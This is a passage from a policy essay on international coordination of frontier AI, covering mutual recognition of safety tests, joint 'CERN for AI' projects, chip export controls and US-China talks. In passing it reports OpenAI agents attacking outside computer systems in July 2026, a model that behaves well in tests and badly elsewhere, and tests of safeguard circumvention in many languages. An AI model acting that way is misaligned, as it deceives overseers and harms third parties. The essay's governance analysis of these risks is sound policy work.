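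The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Regulators abroad who thought they were relying on the FAA were relying on Boeing for some of the most important judgements. A government that accepts another's certificate also relies on whoever did the delegated checks. The same problem could arise in AI, where the developer often knows far more about its model than any outside evaluator.

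Recognition also spreads a checker's mistakes. If ten regulators examine an aircraft separately, one may notice what the others miss, but if nine of them rely on the tenth, they all miss whatever it misses. The OECD's estimate for chemicals does not include this drawback of avoiding duplication.

EASA could stop relying on one certificate without abandoning the whole arrangement, because it still had its own engineers and the legal power to ground aircraft. A country that closed its AI testing institute because it considered a partner's good enough would not have that option. Recognition can therefore save governments the cost of repeating tests, but they still have to pay to maintain their own ability to test.

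Withdrawing trust would be harder in AI for two further reasons. First, regulators can ground an aircraft and a developer can cut off access to a closed model, but nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Nicolaidis and Shaffer raise a similar difficulty with satellite television, which a government can hardly stop its citizens from watching. Second, two crashes in five months were obvious, but a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere might go undetected for much longer.

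The nine foreign authorities on the review team included China's. It is encouraging that Chinese and American officials examined the certification of an American aircraft together during a trade war. But both countries flew the MAX and wanted it to be safe, and neither expected to lose a strategic advantage by admitting the other's experts.

### What the AI institutes have tested together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing AI has to a group of cooperating regulators. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's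 AI Security Institute. China is not a member.

Members have published three joint testing exercises. The first was in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, among other things, and found that small differences in method could change the results.

The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past the models' safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by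 language and type of harm. The reliability of the scoring varied too, because the AI programs that graded the answers did not always agree with human reviewers. A state that accepted a safety test run only in English could therefore accept a model that was less safe for its own citizens.

In July 2025 the members turned to testing AI agents. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored. According to AISI, the aim was to work towards common best practices.

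The participant lists for the second and third exercises include nine of the network's ten members but not the United States, which has most of the frontier developers.

These exercises identified where AI testers' methods differed, roughly as the OECD's experts did for chemicals before 1981. The network's first guidance on best practice, completed in 2026, covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, record their work and draw out a model's full abilities. The last is especially important for recognition because a model can seem harmless when the tester gave it poor tools or too few attempts. A careless institute, or one that wants a developer to pass, can therefore produce a reassuring result without falsifying anything.

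Secrecy also makes it harder for one state to accept another's safety checks. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as they can about their aims and methods but withhold some details, such as test questions about biological weapons and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing those details would help attackers, but without them a foreign government has to take the most important tests partly on trust, unless the institutes share the details privately.

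No government appears to have formally agreed to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own. The European Union's AI Act allows testing bodies in other countries to certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric identification systems, if their governments have an agreement with the Union. This does not extend to evaluating frontier models. The network's guidance does not oblige members to accept one another's evaluations, and many members have no compulsory pre-release test that a foreign one could replace. The American standards agency that houses CAISI said in February that CAISI would keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement science (NIST, 2026).

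### The pull of the laxest checker

Recognition spares careful and careless developers alike the time lost to repeated tests. A state might reasonably expect this to ease competition with other countries, but recognition by itself does not make anyone more careful, and it can make things worse.

If three states require safety levels of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on the race model's scale from 0 to 1, a developer that wants to sell the same model in all three must reach 0.8. If the states recognise each other's rules, it can qualify in the laxest state and sell everywhere with 0.3. Mutual recognition therefore lowers the level needed to sell everywhere from the highest requirement to the lowest. Developers in the strictest state must still reach 0.8 at home, so they have a reason to move or to lobby for a weaker law. Their government cannot protect them by excluding less safe models, because it has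 agreed to admit them.

Recognising certificates carries a similar but smaller risk. The rule stays at 0.8, but developers may take their models to whichever checker is quickest to pass them. If states recognise test results instead, each state keeps its own rule and makes the final decision, so a developer gains only by finding a laboratory that tests badly.

Reputation would limit the damage. A bank choosing a model may prefer one that has passed the strictest tests, and a developer may want to show that its model has. Governments can also refuse to recognise a country whose rules are too weak. But a government that refuses every country below a certain level has set a minimum standard, and if its partners do the same, the standard becomes multinational. After *Cassis de Dijon*, the European Union did this for many products that could hurt people, such as toys and machinery. It set common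 safety requirements and had its members recognise each other's checks against them.

*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 United Nations University article by the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, proposes something similar for AI. Marwala worries that developers will move to places with fewer rules and that small companies cannot afford to comply with dozens of different systems. He proposes that governments recognise each other's core safety standards, using definitions of unacceptable risk agreed through bodies such as the United Nations and the G20. Developers would carry "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored each model.

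The passports would depend mainly on the shared definitions, because without them a passport from a lax state would count as much as one from a strict state. Marwala expects international institutions to help develop ways of checking the passports, but does not say who would stop recognising those from a state that issued them too freely. An international body that certified each state's rules and enforcement could fill that gap.

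### Models that never cross a border

Mutual recognition applies when someone wants to sell or use a product in another country. It therefore does not cover models that a lab keeps for its own research or that only an army uses, and the European Union's AI Act has the same gap.

Mutual recognition tied to market access leaves out some of the most serious cases. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems in July 2026 were running on models the company had not released, according to IFP, an American think tank. No agreement about market access would have required anyone to test those models beforehand. IFP also warns that as AI does more of AI research, the gap between what companies use internally and what they offer the public could grow. Tests required for market access would then be less and less informative about the most capable systems.

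Recognition can therefore help with lost sales, but it does almost nothing to ease the fear of losing strategic position. In principle, however, states could recognise inspections inside laboratories as well as tests on products. The chemical system already relies on each government to inspect the laboratories on its territory. British inspectors could check how a London lab tests and contains its unreleased models, and the United States could accept their findings. A separate rule would first have to require the lab to admit inspectors and contain its models, because recognition does not create that obligation.

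### Recognition as preparation for a common minimum

The best argument for starting with mutual recognition is that states cannot enforce a common minimum until they can measure the same thing in the same way. A treaty might require that no model give substantial help with a biological weapon. If American and Chinese testers got different results from the same model, each government could accuse the other of cheating, and neither could prove its case.

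The regulation of chemicals offers some support for this view. In 1981, the OECD's members agreed to accept each other's data. A year later, they agreed that governments should have enough information to assess a new chemical's hazards before anyone sold it, and most then set up systems requiring companies to notify them. Common tests made this common duty easier to define, but the members had already shown they were willing to act together in 1973, when they jointly restricted PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals.

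Nicolaidis and Shaffer add that regulators who work together for years tend to bring their standards closer without being ordered to. IFP would build on this by having countries with national AI institutes write joint guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research and develop the technical means to verify agreements. It would also have the United States work directly with China on both, through the two governments' existing dialogue on AI.

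Mutual recognition can begin most safely with test results. States would agree on test methods, accept data from one another's institutes and let foreign experts inspect those institutes regularly, much more often than the ten-year interval that suits chemical laboratories. Each state would keep its own limits and its power to refuse a model, so developers could not avoid a strict state's rules by qualifying in a lax one. Members of the present network could start now, since they already test models together. Chinese and American testers are further from such an agreement, but they could begin by running the same harmless tests on the same open-weight model and comparing results, which would not require either country to reveal secrets.

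## A single international project to develop frontier AI

Common rules and mutual recognition both leave each country with its own developers, who still gain by getting ahead of foreign rivals. A joint project would bring those developers, or at least their most advanced work, into one organisation. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954. They also use the name for two other proposals that would do much less to reduce the race.

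### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Some want member states to fund a shared laboratory for safety research, which would produce tests, auditing tools and data that private companies have little reason to provide. Chatham House, a British research institute, discusses this version and its difficulties. The laboratory would probably not build the most capable systems itself, so it would depend on companies for access to them, and its researchers would work less closely with the people who build them. It could ease the race indirectly by making safety cheaper, but a developer that skipped precautions would still move faster than one that took them.

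Others mean computing power that governments buy together. Europe already has EuroHPC, a partnership that pools money for supercomputers. *Compute for Good* lists EuroHPC's members as the European Commission, 35 states and three private partners, and puts its budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. *CERN for AI*, from the European think tank CFG, argues that more shared computing could let Europe build its own frontier models. That might help Europe's economy and independence, but it would add a competitor to the race.

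The third option is a joint project that builds frontier AI for all its members. It is the only one of the three that would directly change what a state gains by getting ahead. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* compares AI development today to a world where people construct buildings alone, without enough time or expertise, because the law forbids them to team up or because they distrust one another's countries.

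### How sharing the result changes the race

Each member of a joint project gets an agreed share of the profits and access to the AI, whichever country's scientists make the breakthrough. If the project spends six more months on safety, every member waits six months and none falls behind another. The project can therefore set its pace and safety budget by weighing the danger against what members lose by waiting.

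In the race model, the level of safety a leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity between the two sides. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can therefore maintain complete safety if sharing the result reduces enmity from 1 to 0.3.

Members of a joint project would still have to want safety. Even without a rival, governments that expect AI to cure diseases or make them rich may be impatient to develop it, and designs for a joint project differ in how much they would slow development.

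### A project owned by democracies

The most detailed design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan's two main aims are to give one project a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time and to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The author describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

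The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other governments and large companies could buy in later. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because the United States would presumably refuse that. Taiwan would not be a founder either, despite its chip factories, so that China would be more willing to join.

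| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| the other eight founders together | 15% |
| all countries that respect the limits on outside development | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population |
| other countries and companies that buy in | 23%, with votes for countries only |

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' agreement is the more reliable check. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent open to them, at most 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52 per cent would be just over two-thirds of those. The United States could then win any vote alone but would still need five other founders to agree. The draft treaty in Forethought's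 *An international project to develop AGI* doesn't require the founders' agreement, so it might not restrain the United States.

The plan would also put half the data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. Forethought concedes that the United States might reject the switches, in which case each founder could instead own some of the chips and destroy its own if the others broke the agreement.

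One or more existing companies would develop the AI under contract, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. This would speed up AI development at first. Forethought accepts that in return for a lead long enough to let the project slow down or stop later, when AI begins to improve itself. This is a bad trade if governments that have paid for a large lead then refuse to use it for safety.

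The author has since become more hesitant about the idea. Self-improving AI software may cause a smaller burst of progress than they first thought, and companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. In that case there would be less need to accept the dangers of a monopoly.

### An American-led partnership of allies

Belfield's partnership would also unite the United States with its allies, but it would give the allies less power. The American government would make the decisions, though allies and companies could state their views and leave if they were unhappy. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with allies in three tiers. Countries in the higher tiers contributed more money and received more technology and earlier access. Belfield considers CERN a poor comparison because particle physics has few military uses.

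The members would include countries such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. They would begin by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance, building one large data centre and training a frontier model with thorough safety tests. If this pilot succeeded, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger data centre and model, so no member would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at the start.

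Users in member countries could use the finished model over the internet. The project might also send the model's weights to licensed organisations, much as a uranium enrichment plant supplies power stations. It might monitor these organisations to prevent them from copying the weights or changing them in dangerous ways.

Belfield would not ban companies from training their own frontier models. Instead, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership until it moved on to the next generation. Companies could join the partnership, build smaller models or adapt its models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a project run by the American government alone, points out that buying up the necessary computing power could amount to a ban in practice. Buying it up would work best against companies in member countries, since China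 can make some chips itself.

China would be outside the partnership. Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage, but thinks the partnership could later reach agreements with China and perhaps admit inspectors.

### One lawful developer for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a project that would include both the United States and China and be open to all other countries. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to train AI using more than 10²⁴ FLOP of computation, the same limit as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted later. Member states would make cloud companies block larger training runs. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them, or the equipment to make them, to countries that stayed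 out or broke the rules.

MAGIC would try to build safe systems before powerful ones. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs they could understand and prove safe. They would add capabilities slowly, and stop if they could not prove the existing system was safe. The first products would be narrow scientific tools for fields such as medicine, and MAGIC could share the resulting discoveries with every member at almost no extra cost.

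Starting at GPT-4's level would be much harder now than in 2023. Anyone can download models that are more capable than GPT-4, so the project would spend its first years behind systems already in wide use. Hausenloy and colleagues also leave aside how to persuade governments to accept the ban, although the plan depends on it.

| | Project of democracies | Allied partnership | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
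| China's place | invited, but not a founder | outside | inside, ideally as a leading sponsor |
| Who decides | the United States on ordinary questions, with other founders on major ones | the United States | member states, under voting rules still to be written |
| Limit on outside development | members need approval above 10²⁷ FLOP, and other countries that exceed it lose AI trade | the partnership gets the newest chips first | a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |

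### Building outside the project

A joint project ends the race only among its members, and only if they stop building frontier AI outside it. Suppose two members each own half of a project whose success is worth 1 point, so each expects 0.5. One of them starts a secret project with a 20 per cent chance of finishing first, and would keep the whole point if it did. Its expected payoff rises to

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

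A member gains by cheating unless the cost of the secret project and the risk of punishment together exceed 0.1. The cheat may have a better chance than an ordinary rival, because its scientists can learn from the joint project. The other member knows this and has the same temptation.

Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a joint project would not by itself eliminate competing companies or remove a powerful country's reasons to start its own national project. A very large joint project would occupy many of the world's chips and researchers, but Bostrom doubts that any project feasible now would be large enough to gain a commanding lead.

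Finke assumes that this problem has been solved. In Finke's scenario, states have already agreed to limit the computation used for training, and creating a global project is one possible condition for relaxing the limit. The project could then exceed the original limit while everyone else remained bound by it.

A joint project therefore needs an enforced limit on outside development, which is itself a very strict common minimum rule. One reason for states to add a joint project to such a limit is that a monopoly is easier to check. Inspectors outside the project only have to look for large training runs, since any they find is a violation, whereas if several countries were allowed to train frontier models, inspectors would have to find out whether each one was doing so safely. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, conclude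 that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. Less invasive monitoring could matter a great deal to China, which, according to Chatham House, cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

With the project, countries would also give up less by obeying the limit. Under a simple ban, a country loses the benefits of more advanced AI, but with a joint project it can expect some of them from a developer that it partly owns.

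Finke rates the creation of a global project as easy to verify but hard on national sovereignty, with little precedent. If the agreement names a country whose participation is essential, that country could keep the limit in force for everyone by refusing to join.

### The Baruch Plan and Intelsat

Governments have considered an international monopoly over a dangerous technology once before. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan for nuclear energy to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and license and inspect the rest. No great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its atomic bombs only after the controls were in place.

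The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, wanted countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, and would not give up its veto. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its programme while the United States still had the only bombs. The same dispute could arise if China had to close its frontier labs before it had any real say in a joint AI project.

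The two sides are more evenly matched today. China already has capable AI developers and the American lead is a matter of months, so an agreement would not give either side a monopoly. Control over materials is harder, however. A nuclear authority could have taken charge of the world's uranium mines, but no authority could collect every copy of a published AI model. An AI authority would have to control chips instead.

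Forethought bases its model on Intelsat, a successful project that several governments founded in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites. Intelsat was based in Washington, and the United States dominated it in its early years. Members owned shares, and their votes depended largely on how much they invested and how much they used the network. Other countries gradually gained influence, partly through a second chamber where each country had one vote. Private companies worked under contract, and members earned a return on their money. Intelsat eventually became a private company.

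Intelsat is good evidence that countries will join an organisation dominated by the United States if they get a useful service, a profit and the prospect of more influence later. Forethought's draft treaty would be temporary, as Intelsat's founding agreements were. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

Intelsat still had competitors. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival system called Intersputnik, and several countries launched national or regional satellites, as Bostrom notes. Intelsat could prosper anyway because a second satellite network endangered nobody, but a second AGI project might be dangerous. Each new member also made Intelsat's network more valuable by giving everyone more people to call, whereas a government may want advanced AI precisely because its rivals do not have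 it.

### Leaving out the main rival

A joint project between the United States and its allies might make the race with China safer by lengthening their lead. The United States has most of the leading labs, but its allies have chip factories, chipmaking machines, skilled researchers and cheap electricity. Together they could pull further ahead than the United States could alone.

The danger comes from how China might respond. Belfield thinks that a country with no chance of winning could accept American dominance, negotiate, or try to stop the project through coercion such as sanctions, cyberattacks, a blockade or threats to bomb data centres. It might also take risks with safety, like the very hostile followers in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Rendall and colleagues point out that scholars since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth in power as a cause of war. A project meant to give one alliance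 a decisive lead would give China good reason to expect a shift in power against it.

Belfield replies that an allied project would worry China less than a purely American one, because an American president could not easily plan a surprise attack without allies and companies learning of it. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run would start and how much computation it would use, and they could share some of this information with China.

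This is a fair argument against a national project like the "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI that an American congressional commission recommended in 2024. It is less persuasive when the comparison is with the present, because China may find competing American companies less threatening than one project backed by a dozen governments.

Forethought's proposal would offer benefits to win over countries outside the project. A country would qualify if it trained no model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and did not attack members. It would then receive access to AI services, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. This resembles the bargain between leader and follower in Stafford and Trager's model.

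These terms would not give China much. It has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so its free share of the project would be a little under 1 per cent. If it became a member it could buy more, but even the whole 23 per cent on sale would leave it with less than half as many votes as the United States. The promise about sovereignty would hold only if whoever controlled the AI chose to keep it. China might accept if it feared losing control of AI more than American dominance, but otherwise it would probably keep its own labs.

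### Power, secrets and control

Because a joint project would have no equal, whoever controlled it might be able to dominate other countries or their own citizens. Belfield estimates that a partnership could cut the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one, and Finke warns that a global project could become powerful compared with any of its member states. Supporters reply that frontier AI is already in very few hands, and that governments afraid of one another will insist on checks. Forethought adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than any single democracy.

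These replies make a good case for preferring a joint project to a national one, but a weaker case for preferring it to several regulated companies, none of which has all the power. The shutdown switches and encrypted weights would help only if they still worked after the host country's soldiers had seized the data centres.

A single project could also choose the wrong approach to alignment, and no independent developer would be working on a better one. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest the project could consist of up to nine laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but this would make the project harder to secure and control.

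Security is one of the strongest objections to a joint project. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large organisation can keep secrets, since the American military employed about 130,000 people on it while concealing its purpose. The military was much less successful at hiding the work from the Soviet Union. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who worked on the bomb, was perhaps the most important of several Soviet spies. Bostrom thinks an AI project with staff from many countries, some possibly under diplomatic protection, would be even harder to secure.

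Belfield would keep the data centres in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Staff might have to accept intrusive background checks, travel limits and windowless offices, which would slow research and put off recruits. Strict security also means that member governments kept out of the laboratory cannot easily tell what it is doing. This would be especially hard to resolve if China were a member. Chinese scientists at the centre of the project could take its methods home, but if they were excluded, China would have little reason to trust what it was told.

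Members might also quarrel over who is in charge. Requiring unanimous decisions could paralyse the project, while American control would make other countries wonder whether they would get their share. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States kept them out of decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

Allies have some protection because the United States needs their chips and machines. They could withhold these or threaten to start their own project, although Belfield doubts that countries such as Japan and South Korea, which rely on American military protection, would go that far. Their bargaining power would be greatest before the project succeeds, so they would have to secure their votes and shutdown switches at the beginning.

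Private companies would keep developing frontier AI while governments negotiated. Hiring existing labs would save time, but rushing the project would create other risks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a centralised American project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement does, and the same could be true of an international project.

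### Shares instead of a treaty

Bostrom's "open global investment" model is meant to give countries a stake in one another's success without a joint project. Private companies would develop AGI within rules set by governments, and people all over the world could buy shares in these companies. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could invest too, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares might carry a thousand times as many votes as others, so that a foreign investor could receive profits without gaining much control.

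Investors would need to know that the American government would not take the company once it became valuable. The government could promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. The company could keep some data centres abroad, or install switches that would allow a large enough group of countries to shut down its data centres.

This would be much easier to start than a treaty organisation. Company law already exists, private investors would provide the money, and AI companies would probably prefer this arrangement to giving up their independence. Alphabet and Meta have been public companies for years. Influential people in rival countries who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose sabotage.

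Bostrom argues that wide shareholding would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. On the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (maximum inequality), he puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and a project owned equally by all Americans at 0.96. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and an international project that gave something to every country could be more equal than either.

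Owning a share of a rival's AI company would probably have only a small effect on the race. Suppose China owned 20 per cent of the leading American company and cared only about the profits. An American success would then be worth 0.2 to China instead of nothing, so enmity would fall from 1 to 0.8. With a lead of 0.3, the level of safety the leader could maintain would rise from 0.3 to 0.375.

Dividends can make up for a country's lost sales but not for military weakness. Bostrom expects that the United States might restrict exports of its most capable AI, and that rivals would therefore keep their own programmes even if they had invested heavily in American AI companies. He thinks rivals might step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing would probably end in catastrophe. Until then, countries could buy shares in one another's companies while negotiating a limit on development.

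## Which states have to take part, and what they have agreed so far

Common rules, mutual recognition and a joint project can each have few members or many, and the membership determines which race the arrangement can end. For example, Belfield's joint project would include only the United States, its allies and private companies, while MAGIC would be open to every country.

| Members | Race they can end | Race that remains |
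|---|---|---|
| allied democracies | among developers in countries such as the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea | between the United States and China |
| the United States and China alone | between the two countries with the strongest developers | with any third country that keeps building |
| a wide group that includes both | almost every cross-border race | with states that stay out or cheat |

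### Why an agreement among allies leaves the main rivalry

Democratic allies could probably agree soonest, which is one reason Amodei puts them ahead of China in his plan. Their AI institutes already test models together. Common minimum rules would stop an American lab from escaping strict rules by moving to Canada or Britain, and mutual recognition would spare exporters some repeated tests.

All of this could work perfectly without changing the rivalry with China. The frontier developers outside China are nearly all American, so Congress could bind them without a treaty. Including US allies would add Mistral and a few others, most of them well behind. In the race model, a strict rule that binds the leader but not the follower lets the follower win with fewer precautions, even if the leader's allies also adopt the rule.

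The allies matter much more as suppliers. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the chips, memory and chipmaking machines that frontier AI needs, so together with the United States they can slow China's AI development without its consent.

### Chip controls instead of an agreement

Export controls bar companies from selling certain goods abroad without a licence. Governments can impose them without China's agreement or inspections of Chinese laboratories, though they still have to catch smugglers. The controls are meant to lengthen the American lead, whereas a safety agreement is meant to make a short lead less dangerous.

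Anthropic regards chips as China's greatest weakness in AI. It cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips use. Better algorithms can make up for some of the shortage, but researchers also need chips to find them. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

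Yet American computing capacity is already roughly seven times China's, and the lead is still only four to nine months. Anthropic says this is because Chinese labs get around the controls and distil American models. If that is right, stricter enforcement could lengthen the lead considerably, but it would achieve less if Chinese labs have kept up mainly through their own talent.

The American government is following this strategy. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China had ordered few of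 them because it was trying to build its own. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind, but the controls will have less effect if it succeeds.

Controls can also make the rivalry more hostile. In the race model, the leader can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.6. If controls lengthen the lead to 0.4 but resentment raises enmity to 0.8, the level falls to 0.5. Controls therefore make the leader safer only if they increase its lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. They work best when enmity is already near its maximum.

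The chip controls are a serious grievance for China. Loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in September, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. That also gives the United States something valuable to offer in a negotiation. Belfield proposes letting a country regain access to chips by regulating AI well. Anthropic favors talking to China about safety while tightening the controls, but American negotiators would then be asking for restraint without offering one of the things China most wants.

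### The objection to a closed club

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their AI rules, share chips with trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) objects that the dangers would not stop at the coalition's borders. A disease designed with an AI model's help would kill people whether or not their government was a member.

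Ryan argues that a closed group could not verify what happens in countries outside it, where some of the risk lies, and would lack legitimacy with states that had no part in writing the rules. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's safeguards were meant for rivals as well as friends. Excluding other states would also weaken democracies' standing as rule-makers, which depends on letting others take part.

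Many of the states outside the coalition would be poor countries that are especially vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks because they have weak cyber defences and few spare hospital beds. Ryan proposes giving the most exposed states a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Under this proposal, the UN General Assembly would begin work on verification before the next large advance in AI. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

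Ryan acknowledges that inspections are hard to negotiate. Countries spent about a decade on a system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan concludes that work on inspections for AI should start early.

The point about verification is persuasive, since an allied club cannot inspect a lab in Beijing. But a wider group does not solve this problem by itself. An international body could restrict American and Chinese systems only if both governments let it, so agreement between those two remains the hard part. Other countries matter more once they agree, because one of them could eventually catch up, as Scher and colleagues warn.

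Excluded countries can also form their own clubs. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If the United States leads one group and China the other, neither group can end the race between the two countries.

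Another proposal from the Security Council meeting was better suited to a wide membership. Amodei asked governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. A ban on using AI this way would not slow any frontier lab, so countries would accept it more easily than a limit on the speed of AI development, but it would do little about the race.

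### Asking Beijing directly

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning American think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the United States should have raised the pace of AI development with China at their September talks. The think tank believes the two governments do not need to trust each other for this, as long as both understand what losing control of AI would mean. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Party leaders probably worry less about their own labs than about an American lab rushing out a dangerous model, so they have a selfish reason to want American labs to be careful.

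The centre recommended that the talks aim for five results:

1. an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns;
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slower development;
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a declaration that both sides should publish their research on alignment and control;
5. a joint statement by Trump and Xi about the risk of losing control.

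The United States could carry out the fourth recommendation even if China did not. If Chinese labs used American methods to control their own models, everyone would be safer.

The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television. Many observers read the post as setting out China's conditions for the talks. One condition was that the two sides distinguish real threats from ordinary technological competition. The other was that the United States show that its rules work equally well against its own companies, for example through outside audits.

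The think tank believes the United States has mostly met the second condition. The federal government has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, while its framework for testing frontier models exempts Chinese open-weight ones. But the framework is secret, and an Illinois law will not require independent audits of frontier models until January 2028. Chinese officials therefore have little evidence so far with which to check whether American labs are under control.

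### The September agreement

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in New York, where Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng shortly before Xi's summit with Trump at the White House on 24 September. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

The White House published the results late the next day. The United States and China had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed on a communication channel for incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published nearly identical terms in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It said the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next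 exchange in November, and that the two sides "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference has no practical effect, but it shows that the two governments can describe the same agreement differently.

The think tank therefore got the emergency line it wanted, at least in principle, and regular talks that might one day cover pacing. Xinhua's list contains no definition of a security threat, no promise to publish safety research and no joint statement on losing control of AI.

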